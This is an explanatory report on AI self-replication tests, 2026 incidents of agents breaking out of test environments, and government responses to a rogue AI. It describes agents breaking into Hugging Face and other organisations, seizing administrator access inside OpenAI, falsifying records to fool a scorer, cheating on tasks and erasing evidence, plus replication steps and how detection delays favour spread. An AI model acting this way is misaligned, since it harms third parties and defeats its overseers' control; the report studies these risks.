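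### Whether newer tests change the picture

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that AI systems did not consistently show the abilities they would need to escape human control. When they tried, they usually failed in basic ways or were easy to detect. To escape, an AI would have to combine several of these abilities over a long period in the real world, which the report described as "beyond current systems". Its evidence on replication included tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were already old when the report was published.

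Palisade's results, which came out three months later, weaken part of that judgement. They show that models can break in, copy themselves and restart in one sequence, at least against easy targets, but not that they can do so for weeks or against defended machines.

A test from June 2026 lasted longer. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, which uses an AI model to decide how to attack each machine. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 467*, the researchers work at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow. They released the worm fifteen times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines.

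On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 of the 33 machines, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm also used public security notices to exploit three flaws that became known only after the model's training ended, so defenders can't assume that an older model will be unable to exploit new flaws.

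Import AI puts the chance of completing a single attack at about 37 percent, even with ready-made tools for the copying step. But the worm's copies could keep trying, and there was no central machine whose loss would stop them all. If every attempt had an independent 37 percent chance, three attempts on each machine would have reached 75 percent of them. The worm had reached only 62 percent after a week, which suggests that some machines resisted it however often it tried.

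The researchers did not try to make the worm stealthy, and they built in features to contain it. Ordinary security measures still work against it, including repairing known flaws, cancelling stolen passwords and disconnecting infected machines from the network.

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic announced the most recent result, from tests of whether models could spread through poorly secured household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model's weights) could carry out the individual steps but struggled to complete them all in sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests that left out some of the security.

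Extrapolating from its own tests, Anthropic expected small models to be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, though it expected such systems to spread slowly. The forecast comes from a company that competes with the developers of open models. The result still suggests that fairly capable agents may be able to run on much less powerful machines, which weakens Ricón's hope that useful copies would need large data centres.

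AI companies now give replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues point out that Anthropic no longer treats it as a reason to require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has moved it to a category of risks that it studies but that no longer delay a model's release.

### What the tests show about borders

Palisade's four-country chain is the clearest technical evidence against the claim that a hostile AI would be confined to one country. Moving between the United States and Finland was no obstacle to the agent, because a computer sends data to a foreign address the same way as to a domestic one. A country could block such a connection, but most countries leave their networks open to ordinary foreign traffic. An agent's traffic can look ordinary, since companies that work with AI transfer large models and start new ones every day.

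The chain involved machines from three providers in four countries. If the copies had been hostile and the machines had belonged to strangers, investigators might have needed help from several companies and governments within three hours. In the experiment, the researchers had rented every machine themselves, so the AI was very easy to contain even across borders. They could shut down all the copies without asking anyone.

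The experiment also shows that publishing a model's weights makes it easier for the model to spread. In some successful runs, the agent noticed that the model it was supposed to copy was available on a public website and downloaded it, though nobody had suggested this. A government that watched for large files leaving an infected machine would have missed those copies, because the weights never came from that machine.

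Copying itself would be harder for a leading closed model. It would first have to get its weights out of its developer's computers, and those weights are probably several times larger than the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B. It would then need a target with enough powerful chips to run them. Owners of such machines probably monitor them more closely than owners of television boxes do.

### Defences, survival and growth

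None of these experiments shows that an AI could spread across the internet in large numbers. Whether a population of copies grows depends on how many new copies each one makes before somebody removes it, much as an epidemic depends on how many people each patient infects. Call this number *R*. It is roughly

*R* = *n* × *f* × *q*,

where *n* is the number of machines a copy can examine before its removal, *f* is the share of those machines that have both suitable chips and a flaw the copy can exploit, and *q* is its chance of success against such a machine. The population grows if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1.

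Palisade measured *q* and fixed *n* and *f* by giving the agent a suitable target. Suppose *q* is one-third, as it was for Qwen3.6-27B, and one machine in 10,000 is suitable. A copy that examines 1,000 machines then makes 0.03 new copies on average, so the outbreak ends almost at once. It would have to examine 30,000 machines to make one new copy on average. These values of *n* and *f* are invented, but Air and colleagues also think that finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, since few servers on the internet have the necessary chips.

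Time may be less of an obstacle. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that spent an hour on each attempt could make 240 attempts in that time if it had enough targets. Owners might detect a large model sooner, because it would slow their machines. Defenders can reduce *R* by detecting copies faster, which lowers *n*, or by repairing flaws, which lowers *f*. Smaller models raise *f*, because more machines can run them.

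*q* would also be lower against a well-defended network. Palisade's targets had none of the usual systems for blocking suspicious requests or raising an alarm, and their design gave an intruder an unusually direct route from the website to control of the whole machine. The worm's targets were also deliberately vulnerable. We can't infer the success rate against a bank from a rate of 33 or even 81 percent on such machines.

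Researchers have done even less testing of whether copies can survive. The four-country chain lasted less than three hours and the worm trials lasted a week, and no security team hunted for the copies in either case. In METR's rogue replication scenario, the copies would have to survive much longer and spread far beyond the 20 or so machines the worm reached.

People could supply much of what the agents lack. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about an AI getting out of control than about criminals using agents to automate familiar kinds of attack. A criminal can choose the targets, pay for the first machines and release a new version whenever defenders stop the old one. The AI then doesn't need to be inclined to spread or able to survive for long by itself.

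## What AI agents did outside their test environments in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that companies and researchers were training or testing repeatedly got into the computer systems of real organisations. These incidents are relevant to two of the four claims that make up the one-state limit, location and reach. Location is the claim that all the AI's chips are in one country, and reach is the claim that the AI can act only there. Unlike in the replication tests, where researchers had set up every machine that the agents attacked, the agents in these incidents reached systems whose owners had not consented.

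Researchers usually test an agent's hacking ability in a sandbox, which is meant to block or limit its access to the public internet. News reports often say that an agent "escaped" when it left its sandbox, even if it was still running on its developer's computers. In October 2026 the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut distinguished between breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. On a plain reading of these names, an agent breaks out when it leaves its sandbox and breaks in when it enters somebody else's system. It fully escapes only if it runs on computers that neither its developer nor its tester controls. In insider infiltration, the agent stays on its developer's computers but gains power over them. One incident can involve several of these.

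### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began as an OpenAI test of hacking ability and became an attack on Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI and independent investigators each published a report on August 26. The independent report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days at OpenAI and records of about 1,300 agent runs. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

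OpenAI traces the behaviour to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for each other in a service that supplied them with software. By May 26 some had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed one doing so. On June 27 a security alert led responders to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The software service broke down on July 4 under the agents' heavy use, and OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several such warning signs and failed to act on them.

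The new tests involved tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. By mistake, some tasks had no solution, and many of the agents working on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and between July 8 and July 13 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also got onto the internet, where some began looking for information about how OpenAI would score the test.

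The agents thought Hugging Face might have it. On July 11 they got into the company's systems. About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had already been using the shared message board for several hours. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, along with some private data. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

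Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway, mainly to help the group's research into cheating. The agents believed an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had never implemented this check, so the agents could probably have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

The attack slowed on July 12, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, which the investigators could not explain. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on July 20 it found that they had login details that Hugging Face knew an attacker had stolen. OpenAI announced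 its involvement on July 21.

OpenAI's agents had internet access for 11 days before an alert exposed them. Hugging Face stopped the attack about a week before OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

The agents also used other companies' machines. They ran commands in an environment that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and stored files in someone's account at another service. These machines only passed on requests, ran ordinary programs and held files. The models kept running at OpenAI, so OpenAI could stop the agents by working on its own systems. It began disabling the test on July 20, reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work using that family of research models, and found one more version to shut down on July 29. OpenAI needed more than a week to be sure it had found everything, even with full authority over its own machines.

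### Agents inside OpenAI's own systems

The agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's research computing, which fits Sourbut's category of insider infiltration. On July 19 they got administrator access to a cloud system that managed other machines. The same day, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and rebuilt the affected systems.

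Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* cites both his remark and a United Nations scientific panel's definition of loss of control, which is that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. By that definition, OpenAI failed to constrain its agents in July but could still stop them.

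This part of the incident may matter more for containment than the attack on Hugging Face. Plans to stop a dangerous AI by switching off its developer's machines assume that the developer's commands still work and its records are accurate. An AI with administrator control could in principle hide a running copy or cancel a shutdown. Wijk and colleagues also found false entries in about 7 percent of the July agents' records they examined. The entries they noticed were small tests and were meant to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people, but the investigators could not rule out others they had missed.

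### Other incidents before October

PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) describes an earlier case from China, involving an agent that a team affiliated with Alibaba was training. The agent opened a connection from the training servers to an outside computer, and the servers' network traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. Nobody had asked for either. The team's security alerts exposed the activity, which the team first mistook for an ordinary intrusion. Mining could give an AI its own money, though this agent was using its developer's chips.

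The clearest case of an agent affecting a foreign government involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In June, an OpenAI agent got access to non-public Medicare data, according to Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) adds that the agent wrote files to an internal government server. The Australian government learned of this only in September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then announced a forensic investigation to find out whether other government systems were affected.

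Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during hacking tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* distinguishes the year's incidents in which models overcame barriers from those in which testers mistakenly left a route to the internet open while telling the model that it was in a simulation. In the second kind of incident, a model that attacks a real company may be following its instructions, so the attack is poor evidence of hostility, even though it does the company as much damage as a hostile one would.

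In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people and organisations. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, a rough rate of about one in twelve. Fortune (2026) reports that agents running on Mythos created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then erased evidence of their actions. Cross also lists Meta among the companies whose agents left a test environment and reached an outside organisation in July or August.

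### Incidents since October

On October 25 an AI agent got into an internal sales tool at WorkOS, an American company that makes software for developers. WorkOS noticed on October 30, after the agent had copied customer records in bulk, and closed public access to the tool. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that a security researcher then came forward and said the agent had left his sandbox during a test. According to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), WorkOS and an outside firm checked his technical evidence and confirmed that his agent was responsible. He told them he had deleted the data without sharing it.

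The other case involved Epoch AI and agents that apparently used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Trajectory Labs, a research company, had asked the agents for official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. On October 20, about 40 of them began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' login details and private records. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports 36,411 requests to a test page in three hours. Epoch AI set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff and received 487 messages.

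Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a local copy of the website, but some agents recognised the copy and found their way back to the real site. Restrictions that would have stopped a careless program did not contain them. However, the researchers had deliberately told the agents to persist with an impossible task. Epoch AI could not independently confirm which model the agents were using, so the link to Google rests on Trajectory Labs' account.

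The table summarises the incidents with enough detail to compare. Each time runs until the incident was detected or, if that date is unknown, until it was disclosed.

| Incident | Where the agents ran | Systems they reached | Time unnoticed | Who noticed or stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba-affiliated team (reported in March) | The team's training servers in China, presumably | An outside computer | Unclear | The team |
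| Anthropic's tests (from April) | Test environments for Claude | Three outside organisations | Up to four months | Anthropic |
| Medicare (June) | OpenAI's computers | An Australian government server | About three months before Australia knew | Unclear |
| Hugging Face (July) | OpenAI's research computers | Hugging Face in the United States and accounts at other services | Two days at Hugging Face, 11 at OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
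| UK AI Security Institute (summer) | The institute's tests of American models | Real people and organisations | Unclear | The institute |
| Epoch AI (October) | Trajectory Labs' experiment | An American research organisation's website | Noticed while in progress | Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs |
| WorkOS (October) | A researcher's test environment | An American company's sales tool | Five days | WorkOS |

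### Reach without independent resources

The incidents contradict the claim that a hostile AI's reach would be limited to one nation-state. If the agent in the Medicare case was running in the United States, where most of the world's AI chips are, it affected a government across the Pacific without moving to another country. The British tests also used American models and involved people and organisations on the open internet.

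These incidents are much weaker evidence against the location claim. Agents broke out of their test environments and into other systems, including, at OpenAI, their developer's own. But as far as the published accounts show, none installed its own model on a machine that its developer or tester could not switch off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that Samuel Hammond similarly distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a true "rogue AI" that has left its servers and is evading human control. He puts the Hugging Face agents in the first group.

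The WorkOS case is the least certain. The researcher used ARTEX, an automated hacking framework that attackers have combined with models from different companies. If his agent used an open-weight model on his own machine, only he could have switched it off. Once WorkOS noticed the traffic, it could block the agent, but it learned the full explanation because the researcher volunteered it.

In most of these cases, somebody could have stopped the agents at any time but did not know there was a reason to. OpenAI's agents spent 11 days online undetected, almost 100 times as long as Palisade's small model needed to copy itself through four countries. A leading model would have had a much harder task, but a delay that long could be enough for one that was able and inclined to escape.

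Published incidents are also a biased sample, because they would not include an AI that had escaped and stayed hidden. Michael Parekh's *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by late September. Most of these may be trivial. According to Denar.mk, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a former team leader at Anthropic, said that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had limited access and that companies have not publicly reported some other incidents. In December, Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) argued that the ability to detect loss of control had fallen behind what AI systems can do.

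### Amodei's forecast and its critics

In September, Dario Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

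An AI could run a botnet of this kind without fully escaping. It could stay in its developer's data centre and direct small, ordinary programs on the hijacked computers. Switching off the data centre would stop new instructions, but the programs might go on disrupting services such as hospitals and banks in many countries, even though the AI itself had never left the data centre.

Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, thinks the incidents show more about bad security than about dangerous AI. He told Gulf News (*Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*) that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, in sandboxes so lax that no security engineer would have allowed them. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, described the Hugging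 Face attack as negligence.

OpenAI's own chronology gives considerable support to the view that bad security was to blame, since the company found agents with administrator powers on July 5 and restarted its tests two days later. Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern* also supports this view, because only one of the four incidents it compares crossed a real boundary, while two went through a misconfigured one and the last had no boundary to cross. But the OpenAI agents used some previously unknown security flaws, which even a careful company might have missed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) also stresses that nobody had specifically authorised what the agents did in the summer's incidents. Bad security explains how the agents got out, but it doesn't rule out Amodei's fear, because much of the internet is no better protected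 than those sandboxes were.

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that more capable AI would not necessarily escape human control. According to the Indian Express, they partly changed their view after the incidents and now think that companies have applied basic controls less well than the two men expected and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. They still see no general loss of control, because the agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them, people could intervene, and there is little evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own. This seems the fairest reading of what has happened so far, though how a more capable swarm would behave remains unknown. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, is more worried and calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

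Another dispute is over whether an agent could find the computing power to run outside its developer's systems. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, told Gulf News that an agent could arrange to run on a cloud company's hardware, and that nobody could then unplug it because it would be paying for the service or the person paying would not know it was there. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the idea of models reappearing around the world completely unrealistic, because today's best models need massive data centres. He said he would worry more if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems.

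Palisade had published some evidence of that kind in May, though with smaller models and easy targets. Thickstun is also only partly right about data centres. A single copy of a leading model needs only a few powerful chips, though a large population of copies would need thousands. His objection is therefore stronger against a takeover by many copies of a leading model than against a botnet whose machines run simple programs.

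### What has happened since the forecast

No AI had taken over the internet by early December 2026, but the forecast covers March to September 2027, so this is little evidence for or against it. The agents in the WorkOS and Epoch AI incidents each reached a single organisation, which is far short of a botnet. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times, the agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI was unsure why the agent had written them.

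Some people briefly suspected AI when technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US Federal Aviation Administration in November. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, said an unnamed contact believed superintelligence might be responsible, though he also said he was 98 percent certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that the aviation agency's problem was linked to installing a router, JPMorgan's to a software bug and Microsoft's to a shortage of network capacity. Officials and the companies reported no evidence of malicious AI.

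## Exercises and studies of emergency response to an escaped AI

If an AI turns hostile while it is still on its developer's computers, a government can order the developer to stop running it. The United States came close to doing this in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for customers everywhere. Copies on other people's machines are much harder to deal with. No government has yet had to remove such copies in an emergency, so the evidence comes mainly from exercises, technical studies and police experience fighting ordinary malware.

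### The order to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that day. The government did not publish the order, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

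CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive covered only foreign nationals, although people sometimes describe it as an order to shut the models down worldwide. Anthropic cut off Americans too to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no quick way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users.

The government partly reversed the order on June 26 by letting Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. It withdrew the controls completely on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models and report any malicious activity to the government.

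The legal basis was probably a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but had never used it against all foreigners at once.

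Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Nobody claimed that the models had turned hostile. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without being jailbroken. If Anthropic was right, hundreds of millions of people lost a service for 18 days because of a false alarm. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but a government that acts within hours will sometimes be wrong, and each mistake makes the next order harder to defend.

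One government's order was enough because customers could use the models only through services that Anthropic could close. The company was in the United States and obeyed American law, although it disagreed with the decision. A customer in Brazil lost access as quickly as one in California, without any action by Brazil's government.

The order would have done much less against an AI that was already hostile. It cut customers off from the models but did not require Anthropic to delete the weights or to stop its American employees from running them. Agents working inside the company could have continued. To stop them, the government would have had to order the machines shut down and then check that they were off, which could be difficult if the agents had gained administrator powers, as OpenAI's did in July. A ban on foreign employees might also have removed some of the engineers who understood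 the system best.

### Why an order cannot recall published weights

After the July attack, Hugging Face wanted an AI to help analyse the intruders' files, but leading closed models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to the newsletter AI Central, the company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines.

If GLM-5.2 had then turned out to be dangerous, an American order to its Chinese developer, Z.ai, would have had no legal force in China. A Chinese order would have been binding there, but Z.ai could not have switched off a copy in New York. The American government could have ordered Hugging Face to delete its copy, but only if the government knew the copy existed.

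Even very good compliance with deletion orders would leave many copies of a model. If 10,000 organisations each hold a copy, 60 percent of them are in countries that order its deletion, and 95 percent of those obey, then 5,700 copies are deleted and 4,300 remain. The organisations most likely to obey are also the ones that use the model responsibly, so the orders would take a useful tool from defenders like Hugging Face and leave it with criminals.

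### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has used an exercise to study how officials might respond once an AI is already on machines around the world. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour games that RAND ran with different players over two months in 2025. The players acted as cabinet-level officials on the National Security Council advising the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

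Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The officials included people who had worked on defence, diplomacy, trade and intelligence, and some had held very senior posts. All 11 players in the last game were officials, compared with 6 of the 39 in the other three.

Each game started with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The players discussed what to do without knowing who was responsible. The story then moved forward a week, by which time investigators had established that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. They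 did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

In the first half, the players' advice depended mostly on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or forestall Chinese action elsewhere, especially around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would have to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

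A government can't easily do all of these things. Sending warships towards Taiwan would make it very hard to ask Beijing for help with its data centres the same day. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because the AI may be spreading. If the number of infected systems doubled every day, it would grow 128-fold in the week that passes between the two halves of the game.

The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government knew which machines to switch off or could switch them off. Private companies own most of the systems, and some of the robots might have come from foreign manufacturers.

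After learning that the attacker was an AI, the players in all four games wanted to strike back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to setting off electromagnetic weapons. They also worried that another country might take advantage of the crisis to attack the United States. Players in one game pointed out that the AI had probably got into the telephone and data networks that officials would need to organise a response. In two games the players debated whether to encourage the public to destroy suspicious machines. Doing so might stop some attacks but could also wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

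### What the exercise can show

Games like this are good at revealing what decision-makers would want to know. The players in all four games independently wanted a back channel to China before any crisis, which is more persuasive than one expert's recommendation. Smith and colleagues recommend games for problems where people don't yet know which factors matter, and they present their results as a list of things to prepare.

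The exercise's designers wrote the AI's spread across the world into the story, so the exercise is not evidence that an AI would spread that way. The organisers also told the players that the attacker was an AI, so the exercise does not show that investigators could work this out within a week. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents were responsible, even though it had the agents' records on its own machines.

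All the players represented the American side, so the games can't show how China's leaders would have reacted to a request for help. One of their leading theories about the cause might have been that an American cyberweapon had gone wrong. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario between games, and four games are far too few to estimate how often officials would choose one policy over another.

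### Electromagnetic pulse

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), who also co-wrote the RAND report, examines whether the United States could do anything by itself against an AI that had spread worldwide. He chose three options because they might have global effects and might not require long negotiations with other countries. He assumes an extremely capable AI that threatens the survival of the government or of very large numbers of people, because only a threat that severe could justify the damage these measures would do.

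The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that induces sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. The aim would be to destroy the AI's computers or at least the equipment that powers them.

The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, so a one-centimetre wire would pick up 500 volts, which may be enough to ruin small components. Buildings give considerable protection. Metal siding without windows reduces the field to about a tenth, so the same wire inside would pick up only about 50 volts. Large data centres may be especially well shielded because of how they are built. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do to them without setting one off.

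The number of weapons needed is another difficulty. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its maximum over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, and the attackers would have to space them out because the atmosphere takes time to recover after each one.

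The pulses might also harm people more than the AI. They could cause catastrophic damage to the power grids that hospitals, water companies and the teams fighting the AI depend on. An AI with shielded robots or backup copies might recover first. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and fire back. Vermeer concludes that the option is probably not viable, and that if governments know where the AI's machines are, they would do better to cut power to those sites.

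### Shutting down the internet

A government could instead shut down the internet to try to stop the AI's copies from communicating and spreading. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this, which governments could combine.

One emergency response would be to interfere with the border gateway protocol, which networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. A few very large companies run the networks that connect all the others. If these companies withdrew their routes at the same time, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of them are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might restore the routes. A capable AI might also build new routes through smaller networks it controlled.

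Another possibility is to attack the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of this system, and nine of these organisations have their headquarters in the United States. The other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. An American government with a few allies might therefore be able to shut the system down, although the operators have copies of the servers in nearly 2,000 places. Many other computers store recent answers, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail.

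This would hurt people more than it would hurt the AI. People need names because they can't remember thousands of numeric addresses, but a program can store them in a list. It would disrupt simpler malicious programs that rely on names, but Vermeer doubts that it would disrupt a very capable AI.

Governments could also physically disconnect the cables. Undersea cables carry more than 99 percent of internet traffic between continents, and disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points, together with important groups of cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. Some traffic would continue, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of cables, as well as satellites and large companies' private networks. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, who would have to coordinate as the internet failed.

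Any successful internet shutdown would interrupt payments, emergency services, factories and military communications. It would also leave the AI on the machines it was already on, and people would have to find those copies without the internet.

Vermeer mentions that the American government might be able to cut the United States off from the rest of the world by controlling only the large network companies based there. If a hostile AI had all its machines in the United States and no copies elsewhere, this could protect other countries with much less harm than a global shutdown would cause. But the AI would still be in the country with most of the world's AI chips, and some private or satellite links might keep working. Americans would also bear most of the harm.

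### Programs that fight the AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to send other programs after the AI. He describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power with pointless calculations, leaving less for the AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the AI and delete them.

Both would need to break into computers on a large scale. This seems feasible to Vermeer because if one dangerous AI can do this, people can probably build another that can. The hunter might also have more computing power, since governments could give it entire data centres while the hostile AI had to take what it could from machines whose owners were trying to remove it. The hunter would lose that advantage if the hostile AI already controlled a large data centre.

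The hunter needs enough freedom to outwit an intelligent opponent, but not so much that people lose control of it. Strict limits might make it too slow or predictable to win. Digital vermin pose a similar problem. Their designers could include an off-switch, but the hostile AI might find it and turn the vermin off. Without an off-switch, people might never get rid of them. The vermin would also use up computing power wherever they spread, so they could slow hospital and power company computers that the AI had not yet reached.

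Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other two options, though they remain speculative. He suggests layering the measures, starting with the programs, then restricting the internet, and using nuclear explosions only as a last resort. The programs come first because a hunter program would need the internet to reach infected machines, so shutting it down too early would confine the hunter as well as the AI.

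His pessimism applies to the hardest version of the problem. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or separating one network from another. A government would try these first against an AI within its own borders, and they would do far less damage. His study therefore gives no reason to think that a hostile AI confined to one cooperative country would be unstoppable. It does suggest that even the United States would need help from other governments if the AI had spread further.

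### Deciding whether control is recoverable

Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's study, offers a more general plan for emergencies, which starts with whether people can still regain control. If they can, but only with extreme losses, governments need plans for responding. If they can't, a response plan is useless, and the only thing that helps is preventing the situation in the first place.

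The recoverable incidents are either adversarial or accidental. In an adversarial incident, an AI intentionally works against human control. In an accidental one, people lose control because of the way many systems interact. For example, trading agents might compete so quickly that they drain the money from a financial market before anyone can intervene. The framework matches each type with measures at three levels of severity.

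| Severity | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, programs that fight the AI | Automatic off-switches, sandboxes, steps that need a person's approval |
| Class 1 | Division or shutdown of networks, denial of computing power, a joint international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency controls on computing power |
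| Class 2 | Shutdown of power and factories, with catastrophic damage accepted to prevent something worse | Shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders |

Gruetzemacher compares the measures in the last column to circuit breakers, such as the rules that automatically halt stock trading when prices fall too far and the systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. Such measures suit accidents because the problem usually ends once something disconnects the systems. They are also relatively easy politically, so governments could introduce them now. But an AI that resists would adapt to a fixed rule, perhaps by staying just below the level that triggers it, so people would have to keep changing their response.

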